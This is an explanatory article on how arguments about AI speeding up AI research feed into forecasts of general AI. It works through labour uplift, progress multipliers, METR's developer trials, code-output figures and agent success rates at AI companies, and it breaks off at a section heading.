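# How research speed-up arguments feed into forecasts of when general AI will arrive

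## The argument from faster research to earlier general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters disagree about the exact definition, and their predicted arrival dates differ by decades. Many of the earliest dates rest on the research speed-up argument. AI systems already do part of the work of building better AI systems. Their help speeds up the research, and the improved systems help more, so general AI should arrive in fewer years than past progress would suggest.

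In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their largest piece of evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was already making progress about twice as fast as it used to.

### From Good's machine to AI 2027

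Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits the idea to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In a 1965 paper, Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good also thought that someone would probably build such a machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his reasoning about design did not depend on it.

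Good's argument starts with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything and describes what would follow. Present-day forecasters start the feedback loop much earlier, with AI that is useful for AI research but perhaps mediocre at many other tasks. If such AI speeds up the research, general AI arrives sooner, which is how an argument about the aftermath of general AI came to be used to forecast its arrival.

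Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and later Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, wrote equations for the feedback. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it its now-standard name, recursive self-improvement, in 2001. He later started from Good's paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, an essay on how much further improvement a mind gets from reinvesting its gains in itself.

Dated forecasts, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews, developed separately from the argument about faster research. Moravec compared computers with the brain in operations per second and in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010, which he later revised to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed to train something like a human brain and got a median date of 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model then combined this kind of forecast with the argument about faster research. In his model, AI does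 a growing share of research tasks before general AI arrives, which brings the date forward. With Davidson's own settings, the model gave a date of 2040.

The best-known version is a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research. The title is easy to misread, so a later note on the scenario explains that 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

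### What goes into AI progress

Following an ordinary improvement through a lab shows where AI helps. Someone suspects that filtering the training text differently would make a model better. An engineer writes the filter. The team trains a few small models with and without it, and someone decides whether the difference is real and likely to hold at full size. If so, the filter goes into the next big training run.

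*Training compute* is the computation used to train the model itself. *Experiment compute* is what researchers use to test ideas before a main training run. *Labour* is the researchers' work of having ideas, writing code and interpreting results. Labour and experiment compute together produce *software progress*, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods that get more capability from the same computation.

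Software progress and training compute then combine. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures better software by the computation it saves, which allows a single quantity for both:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from software

A company that doubles its training compute while its methods become three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. The rate of software progress is very uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Tenfold a year would mean a millionfold gain over the roughly six years between the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large, and a good part of it probably came from better training data.

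AI contributes mainly through labour. It can write the filter and, increasingly, suggest which filter to try. It can also help design chips, but manufacturing and installing new chips takes years, whereas developers can use a better model for research almost as soon as it exists. For that reason, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software, as do most forecasts of this type.

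### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI already speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up grows as AI improves.
3. Neither bottlenecks nor diminishing returns stop that growth soon.
4. Automated AI research leads on to general AI.
5. So general AI will arrive earlier than past trends imply.

It is easy to show that AI helps researchers, but people disagree about how much. The claim that this help will grow rests on a feedback loop described by Chan and colleagues. As AI systems become better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces AI systems that enlarge it further.

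They also estimate how large the AI research workforce could get. OpenAI has enough computing to generate roughly ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that equals one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, while leading companies employ thousands of people. The calculation does not describe the present, because it assumes AI that matches expert researchers and takes no more computing to run than today's. Research also would not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, because a million of them would have to share the same chips for experiments as a thousand would.

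The argument therefore needs premise 3, on which most of the technical case depends. Chan and colleagues list the frictions: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computation, training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and some processes take time (a large training run can last three months or more). They think automation could overcome all of these frictions, but they call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

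Critics also question an earlier step in the argument, the claim that the speed-up will keep growing. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that recent training methods improve models most on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. Progress on these problems doesn't necessarily make models better at choosing research questions or abandoning hopeless approaches. If it doesn't, the speed-up could level off once AI has taken over the checkable work, well short of full automation.

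People who accept the rest of the argument disagree about how long AI would take to get from excelling at AI research to excelling at everything else. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, whose forecast Salvaggio reports, expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months and to at least match the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier, so the gap could be several years. Lifland and colleagues put a 35–65% chance on AI outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which leaves very little time for such a gap.

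The conclusion also depends on how fast spending on chips grows, which the list leaves out. Past progress came with rapid growth in that spending. If the growth slows because of limits on chip production, energy or investors' willingness to keep funding it, progress will slow too, and AI's help will have to make up for the slowdown before it can bring any date forward. General AI could therefore arrive sooner than it would have without AI's help, but still later than the old trend line implied. AI Futures Project includes both effects in its model for this reason.

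### Speed-ups before and after full automation

"Speed-up" refers to AI's effect on progress in two periods. While people still do some of the research, AI's help brings forward the day when they no longer need to. After that day, AI shortens the time from automated research to general AI. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses three milestones that make this division clearer.

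The earliest is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) counts it as reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company need not have dismissed anyone.

The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It differs from the Automated Coder (AC) in *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. The group's model requires a SAR to also qualify as an AC, so by definition SAR cannot come before AC.

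Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and is the milestone closest to AGI in the ordinary sense. AI Futures Project's test is whether the system, if placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. The group expects TED-AI to come after the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), but warns that its model's conversion of research ability into general ability is very rough.

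Speed-ups before SAR can be measured, because people and AI work side by side and someone can compare output with and without the AI. They also matter a good deal to the forecast date. When the group reworked its treatment of them in December 2025, that change alone pushed its median for an earlier coding milestone back by about two years. Speed-ups after SAR can't be measured yet. The group's simulations of that period range from reaching superintelligence within months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more computing power arrives. A forecaster can expect large speed-ups in one period and small ones in the other without contradiction.

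### Six years of progress, worked through

Suppose general AI is six years away at the current pace of progress. If AI doubles that pace today and the pace stays doubled, general AI will arrive in three years.

The pace might instead start at its old level and double with every two years' worth of progress, because each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster. After *p* years' worth of progress, the pace is 2^(*p*/2) times the old one. Summing the time taken by each small step gives a total of (2 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−3)), or about 2.5 years, for six years' worth of progress. If the pace has already doubled at the start and then grows in the same way, every step takes half as long, and the total is about 1.3 years.

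| Calendar years needed for | First two years' worth | Next two | Last two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace throughout | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Constant double pace | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Old pace at first, then growing | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 2.5 |
| Double pace at first, then growing | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 1.3 |

Suppose that at the old pace of research, SAR would take four years and general AI another two. If the pace starts at that level and grows, SAR arrives after about 2.2 years and general AI follows a little over four months later. The period after SAR therefore shrinks by a larger proportion than the period before it.

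If the pace of research starts at its old level and grows as AI improves, increasing the distance to general AI from six years to twelve, measured at the old pace, raises the total only from 2.5 years to 2.8, because AI covers the extra distance very quickly. If the distance is still six years but the pace doubles only with every four years' worth of progress, the total is 3.7 years, longer than if the pace were constant at twice its old level. So for someone who accepts the compounding, the distance to general AI hardly matters, and nearly all the uncertainty is about how fast the pace grows and how long it can keep growing.

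Taken literally, the formula implies that AI would cover any distance in under 2.9 years, so it can't hold forever. Ord observes that people who use such equations generally expect them to stop matching reality before that point. They need the equations to hold only over the range that matters.

Some forecasters have estimated the odds of a compression of roughly this size. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Among other things, they asked whether progress equal to the six years from 2018 to 2024 could fit into two, an average of three times the old pace. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Eighteen people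 is a tiny sample, but they had thought about forecasting AI or were good at forecasting generally, and they considered the compression unlikely even with AI that strong.

### Trend lines and surveys

The main alternative to this way of forecasting is to extend a trend line. METR measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI systems fail at it too often. According to Chan and colleagues, that length at first doubled about every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, AI will handle projects of several months by mid-2028. This calculation gives an early date without assuming that AI speeds up research.

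Combining the two methods risks counting the same effect twice. AI's help may already be part of why the trend has steepened since 2024, so a forecast that extends the steeper trend and then adds a speed-up for automation could include that help twice. The steepening may also have another cause. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing in late 2025 with the AI Futures Project, thought it plausible that companies had rapidly scaled up one kind of training, reinforcement learning, from 2024 onwards and would be unable to keep increasing it at that rate. If so, the trend should become less steep again.

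Surveys give much later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the median forecasts in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The medians in a survey one year earlier were 2060 and 2164. Some of the 69-year gap between the 2023 medians reflects a real difference, since automating all labour requires businesses to adopt the machines as well as their invention. But framing alone can shift answers to the same question by ten to fifteen years, which suggests that many respondents had no worked-out forecast.

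The gap remains in more recent panels. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026), the median superforecaster's date was 2047 for AI that beats highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming such AI arrives this century.

Their recent record weakens the case for relying on those dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, as did Todd's own extrapolation of trends from March 2025. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. This is a reason to move dates earlier, but it only weakly supports the speed-up argument, since heavier spending or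 a good run of ideas could have caused the unexpected progress just as easily as AI's help with the research.

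## What "twice as fast" can mean

The figure for the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which compared the year to October 2026 with the year before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives larger figures for staff output. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day as they once had. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it.

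These figures can all be right because they measure different things. Forecasts of general AI depend on how fast AI itself improves. Outsiders can rarely observe that directly, so forecasters often estimate it from how much AI helps researchers.

### From lines of code to AI progress

Lines of code are easy to count but are a poor measure of progress. Anthropic calls its own eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. AI-written code is also generally sloppier and less well understood than code engineers write themselves, according to *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a survey of the field by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research.

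An experiment can measure the time saved on a single task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, got as far in about 4.4 hours as people with the older Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Both groups had AI, so the 1.8x measures the gain from using a better model. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast at this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. These speed-ups would not apply to the rest of a researcher's week, much of which is spent on meetings, reading and deciding what to try.

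*Labour uplift* covers the whole job. Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research, April 2026) defines it as how many times faster all of a company's staff would have to work at everything, including meetings, to make up exactly for losing AI.

People who estimate their own uplift tend to answer an easier question, which is how long last week's work would have taken without AI. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week much as before, and 10 hours getting AI to make charts and tests that would have taken 100 hours by hand. That week's work would have taken 130 hours without AI, more than three times as long. But the researcher would never have made most of the charts and tests without AI. If all of them together are worth as much as 20 hours of ordinary work, the week was worth 50 ordinary hours, and the uplift is 1.25x. Greenblatt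 guessed that for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic in April 2026, the easier question might get an answer of 3x to 20x, and that the true speed-up to their engineering was about 1.6x.

Software progress can speed up by yet another factor, because it also depends on experiment compute. The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve with AI's help than without it, counting gains from both software and training compute. METR's doubling doesn't quite measure this, because some of the extra pace had causes other than AI's help. Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply a progress multiplier of about 1.7x.

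### Ten times the speed, or ten times the people

A labour uplift of 10x is worth much more than giving every researcher nine assistants. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside.

Much research happens in sequence. Someone runs a test, notices something odd and changes the next test in response. A researcher in the time warp can do the thinking between tests in a tenth of the time. Ten people working on the same question all have to wait for the same odd result, and they spend part of the day explaining things to one another. Spreading them over ten questions works better, though some of those will be questions that a smaller team had sensibly skipped. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

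Greenblatt calls the gain from faster people serial labour acceleration and the gain from more people parallel labour acceleration, and considers a given amount of parallel acceleration much less useful than the same amount of serial acceleration. The distinction matters for AI workers because they come in such large numbers. Chan and colleagues' figure of 20 million AI researchers for OpenAI is a headcount. To convert it into a labour uplift, a forecaster has to estimate how much faster OpenAI's existing staff would need to work to be equally useful. That multiple would be far lower than the ratio of AI researchers to existing staff.

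Researchers in a time warp would still have to wait for their experiments, because the chips would run no faster than before. Any estimate of how much labour uplift speeds up progress has to account for this wait.

### From doubled progress back to labour uplift

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, starts from a doubling of overall progress and works out how much faster the researchers must be to produce it.

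The first step separates software from training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute + growth in software efficiency

Suppose training compute and software efficiency each used to double twice a year, giving four doublings in all. Progress at twice that pace means eight doublings a year. If training compute still supplies only two, software has to supply six, three times as many as before. Software efficiency would then grow 64-fold a year instead of fourfold. If software had instead supplied two thirds of past growth, or four doublings out of six, it would now have to supply ten out of twelve, which is 2.5 times as many. Doubling overall progress therefore requires software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast, if software's past share was between a half and two thirds.

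The next step goes from software progress to labour, using a *Cobb-Douglas function*, a standard formula in economics for output that needs two inputs:

rate of software progress = constant × labour^*a* × experiment compute^(1 − *a*)

The exponent *a*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters relative to compute. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles the output. Doubling labour alone multiplies it by 2^*a*. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) places this function within a wider family, between those in which labour can more easily replace scarce compute and those in which a shortage of compute limits labour more severely.

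Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so *a* is one half and software progress scales with the square root of labour. Researchers who work four times as fast with the same chips make software progress only twice as fast. The labour uplift is therefore the square of the software speed-up, so software progress that is 2.5 to 3 times as fast implies a labour uplift of 6.25x to 9x. Cotra widens the software range to 2x to 3x because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain, which gives a labour uplift of 4x to 9x.

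That would be enough to double the pace at the start, but not to keep it doubled. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and faster progress uses them up sooner. In the past, hiring and new chips grew quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. They can't grow quickly enough to do that at the doubled pace, so AI's uplift has to keep rising to make up the difference and hold the pace steady.

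Suppose, for illustration, that research input (labour and experiment compute combined) had to grow by 50% a year to sustain the old pace of software progress. At 2.5 times that pace, ideas get harder to find 2.5 times as fast, so input has to grow by a factor of 1.5^2.5, or about 2.8, each year. Hiring and new chips still supply a factor of 1.5, so AI has to supply the remaining factor of about 1.8. Since research input grows only with the square root of labour, labour uplift has to grow about 3.4-fold a year. An uplift that started at 6.25x would have to reach about 10x within five months to sustain that pace.

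Cotra also estimates that Anthropic now needs an uplift of about 10x, though she thinks it could be substantially higher or lower. Her estimate is close to the roughly 12x that Anthropic staff informally report.

The squaring step assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than it would have anyway. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. If experiment compute rises in proportion to labour uplift, 2.5 times the software progress requires only a 2.5x uplift and 2.5 times the chips. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half. This is a serious objection to inferring a 10x uplift from METR's result, and answering it would require knowing how much experiment compute Anthropic added.

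Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent speed-up also happened because progress had become easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. Someone who attributes less of the faster pace to AI labour has to attribute more of it to easier progress.

### How little a modest uplift adds

The same steps run forwards show what a known labour uplift does for overall progress. If software supplied a share *s* of past growth, and both training compute and experiment compute are unaffected by AI, then:

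progress multiplier = (1 − *s*) + *s* × (labour uplift)^*a*

With a labour uplift of 2x and equal weights for labour and experiment compute, software progress is 1.41 times as fast. If software supplied two thirds of past growth, the progress multiplier is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1.41, or about 1.28x. The table gives the results for other uplifts, without accounting for easy ideas running out. Its last column uses Greenblatt's assumptions, which give labour a slightly larger weight.

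| Labour uplift | Software progress, equal weights | Progress multiplier, software half of past growth | Progress multiplier, software two thirds | Progress multiplier, Greenblatt's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.22x | 1.11x | 1.15x | 1.17x |
| 2x | 1.41x | 1.21x | 1.28x | 1.31x |
| 4x | 2.00x | 1.50x | 1.67x | 1.76x |
| 10x | 3.16x | 2.08x | 2.44x | 2.70x |

So a company whose researchers all work 1.5 times as fast would see its AI improve only 11% to 17% faster. Staff would easily notice that they were working faster, but the effect would be hard to see in a chart of benchmark results. If only the engineers speed up, the effect is even smaller. Greenblatt converted his 1.6x engineering speed-up into a progress multiplier of 1.15x to 1.2x.

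### Greenblatt's version

Greenblatt published his conversion seven months before Cotra's. Anthropic had just reported a fourfold productivity gain in the Mythos Preview system card (the document that accompanies a new model), and he wanted to know what the figure would imply if it were true. He doubted it and estimated the actual labour uplift at about 1.55x.

His model has the same form as Cotra's. The exponents are 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, and software supplies two thirds of progress. A labour uplift of 4x makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling overall progress requires a labour uplift of about 5.3x.

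With the same two-thirds share, Cotra's method gives 6.25x before easy ideas start to run out. Greenblatt's 5.3x is lower only because he uses a labour exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5. His estimate is also closer to Cotra's 10x than it looks, because the two measure different things. Greenblatt deliberately ignores the depletion of ideas and estimates what it takes to double the pace at a given moment, while Cotra's 10x is what it takes after months of faster progress.

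The exponent matters much more across the range that Greenblatt finds plausible. If the exponent on labour is 0.7, an uplift of about 3.7x is enough to double the speed of progress, but if it is 0.3, doubling takes about 21x. He understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x.

Anthropic's system card gave a far higher estimate of the uplift needed for a doubling, about 40x, or roughly ten times what the company then observed. If software supplies two thirds of progress, that implies a labour exponent of only about 0.25. With Greenblatt's exponent, a 40x uplift would make overall progress more than five times as fast, although he trusts the formula only for increases below about thirtyfold. He suspected that the staff survey behind the observed 4x mostly captured a general impression. If so, neither the 4x nor the 40x derived from it would be a labour uplift in his sense. The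 pace at Anthropic has since roughly doubled while staff report an uplift far below 40x, which also suggests that the company's estimate was too high.

### When a forecast uses the wrong figure

Treating labour uplift as a progress multiplier makes a forecast too early. Suppose again that general AI is six years away at the old pace. A forecaster who hears that researchers work twice as fast might halve that to three years. If software accounted for two thirds of past growth, and labour and compute have equal weights, a constant 2x labour uplift gives 4.7 years. With a 1.5x uplift, the same mistake gives four years instead of 5.2.

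Labour uplift can still change a forecast a lot, because it is also evidence of how capable AI already is. Greenblatt wrote that if he came to believe in a true 4x uplift, he would cut his median time to the Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was more advanced than he had thought, and relatively little from expecting faster progress afterwards.

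The opposite mistake is to read a progress multiplier as a gain in employee productivity, which makes a forecast too late because AI seems much further from taking over the research than it is. Lifland and colleagues warn that a progress multiplier of 1.7x is a much bigger deal than employees being 1.7 times as productive. With equal weights, that productivity gain would speed up overall progress by only 15% to 20%. A progress multiplier of 1.7x requires a labour uplift of roughly 4x to 6x, even before easy ideas run out.

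Figures for software progress are also easy to misread as figures for overall AI progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that if AI could fully automate AI research, software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. At that median, overall progress would be 4.5 to 5.7 times as fast as before if training compute kept growing at its old rate.

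Some forecasters have to mix quantities because nobody has measured the one they need. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers, to the level expected of an Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2x at the time, an excess over 1x that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder. These gave an arrival date of May 2028.

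Kokotajlo chose 2x after weighing a METR trial that found speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x on individual tasks, an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4x, and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. METR thought its trial result was too low, and Kokotajlo assumed that the speed-up for coding alone would be higher than Greenblatt's 1.7x. His 2x is a reasonable judgement, but the forecast date depends heavily on it. With the other inputs unchanged, starting from the survey's 4x would bring the Automated Coder forward to about September 2027, and starting from the trial's 1.2x would delay it to about May 2029.

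## Evidence from tasks, trials and researchers' reports

Kokotajlo's forecast date for the Automated Coder moves by twenty months depending on whether the starting figure comes from METR's trial or from Anthropic's staff survey. A trial with a control group would normally be much stronger evidence than a survey, but METR itself distrusts the trial result because AI has changed how developers work in ways that the trial couldn't account for.

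### METR's developer trials

METR ran its first trial in early 2025, with 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks from open-source projects they already knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use it. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

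The slowdown result is now dated, because the models were those of early 2025 and most participants had spent less than 50 hours with the AI coding tool. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed matters more today. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI, but the developers thought they had taken 0.8 times as long, so they overrated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. They were skilled and had just finished the work they were judging. Someone who has used AI daily for a year may well judge better, but no later trial has confirmed this.

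METR then repeated the trial with newer models and got the opposite result. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, concludes that recent models speed developers up materially. The figures of 1.04x to 1.2x that Kokotajlo weighed come from this trial. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, when they expected AI to speed up the work.

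A trial can understate the speed-up from AI if developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would make five of them three times as fast and the other five 1.1 times as fast, so all ten would take about 6.2 hours with AI, a speed-up of 1.6x. If the developer withholds the first five from the trial because they don't want to do them by hand, the measured speed-up is only 1.1x.

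Timing individual tasks has also become misleading, because many developers now run several *agents* (AI systems that work through multi-step tasks on their own, running code and reacting to the results) at once. Suppose a developer has three tasks that would each take two hours by hand. The developer starts an agent on each, moves between them, and finishes all three tasks after three hours. Each task took an hour longer than by hand, but the developer did six hours' work in three.

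Both problems make AI look less useful than it is, so the follow-up is best read as a rough lower limit for those developers with the models of that time. It can't give a figure for AI researchers in late 2026, who have much better models and do a lot besides fixing known problems in familiar code. METR has since been exploring other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

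### What eight times as much code implies

Companies' own records cover far more work than any trial, but they have no control group. At Anthropic, the number of lines of code that each engineer added to the company's shared codebase per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It reached about 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

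Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold rise would imply about research. His simplest version treats research as a product of two ingredients, code and everything else (thinking, writing, discussion), and assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time on each. If AI helps only with the code, then:

labour uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time once spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8x

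Code and other work may not combine in this way, but Kwa found that the answer hardly depends on how easily one can be swapped for the other, which economists call the *elasticity of substitution*. One might expect extra code to be worth much less when this elasticity is low, because a researcher would still need the same amount of thinking to produce anything useful. The table gives the results for three elasticities, assuming that researchers divide their time sensibly.

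| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up needed for 8x the code | Share of time then spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to swap) | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
| 1 (the simple version) | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| 2 (easy to swap) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

If code is a poor substitute for thinking, researchers have little use for more of it, so they would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast. That speed would also free most of their coding time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend more of their time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to produce the extra lines. The implied speed-up in research overall is therefore nearly the same in both cases.

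Elasticities far below 0.5 don't fit the facts. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, even instantaneous coding would free only half of a researcher's day, so the other work, and with it the amount of useful code, could at most double.

The share of time once spent coding affects the estimate more than the elasticity does. The formula gives 1.9x if that share is 30% instead of 50%, and 4.3x if it is 70%. Kwa's assumption that AI helps only with code lowers the estimate, since it leaves out any gains from AI in reading, analysis and planning.

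Most of the doubt is about the code, because AI models write longer programs than people do for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which implies an uplift of 2.1x.

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent rise, because AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thought this conclusion was too confident. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it has very little value, the real increase is about 2.7-fold and the uplift about 1.6x.

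Code of little value is probably the larger problem. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were certainly worth something, but nobody at Anthropic had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time, so counting them as four years of output gives far too high a figure.

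After these corrections, Kwa's best guess is that coding agents gave an uplift of about 2.5x in the second quarter of 2026, and he thinks it was probably above 2x. Infobae reported from an Anthropic securities filing in October that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The simple formula turns 45x into an uplift of 6.7x. It seems more likely that the new lines are less useful on average than the old ones, or that the two figures count code differently, than that researchers' real uplift more than doubled in three months. In either case, the line count is becoming a worse guide to uplift as it grows.

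### Success rates on research tasks

Success rates avoid part of this problem, because writing many lines of useless code doesn't count as finishing a task. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that OpenAI researchers gave to agents and that would have taken a person two to four hours. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March.

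Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

How much time such success rates save depends on how much work a failed attempt leaves for the researcher. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, checking an agent's attempt takes twenty minutes, and the researcher must do the task from scratch whenever the agent fails. With a 46% success rate, the average task takes a little under two hours, a speed-up of 1.5x. At 79% the speed-up is 3.1x, and at 25% it is less than 1.2x. The real gains could be larger, since a failed attempt often contains something usable and a hint from the researcher may be enough to fix it. They could also be smaller if the check misses some failures.

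According to the September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention during the previous six months. OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine success and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, so the success rates depend partly on how accurately the classifier labels transcripts.

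Anthropic reports a higher figure, a 76% success rate for Claude in May 2026 on the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it. The rate had risen 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimated that the job was two to three days of human work.

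However, Claude also judged the sessions, and counted a session as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without corrections. The 76% and OpenAI's 46% can't be compared because the tasks and graders were different, but both figures rose quickly, with one roughly doubling in seven months and the other nearly tripling in six.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they presumably keep the ones they expect an agent to fail. Success on delegated tasks therefore overstates how well an agent would do on a random sample of their work. As models improve, researchers delegate harder tasks, which holds down the measured success rate, so it could stay flat even while agents improve rapidly.

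OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, and every category grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category at the start of the year, and technical help and run monitoring grew notably. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction. A small sign of real change also came from outside the agents' own records. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

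Spending grew much faster than success. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by the November instalment. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. These sums show how heavily researchers rely on agents, but they don't measure value, because OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own AI and the researchers pay nothing.

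### Tests of open-ended research

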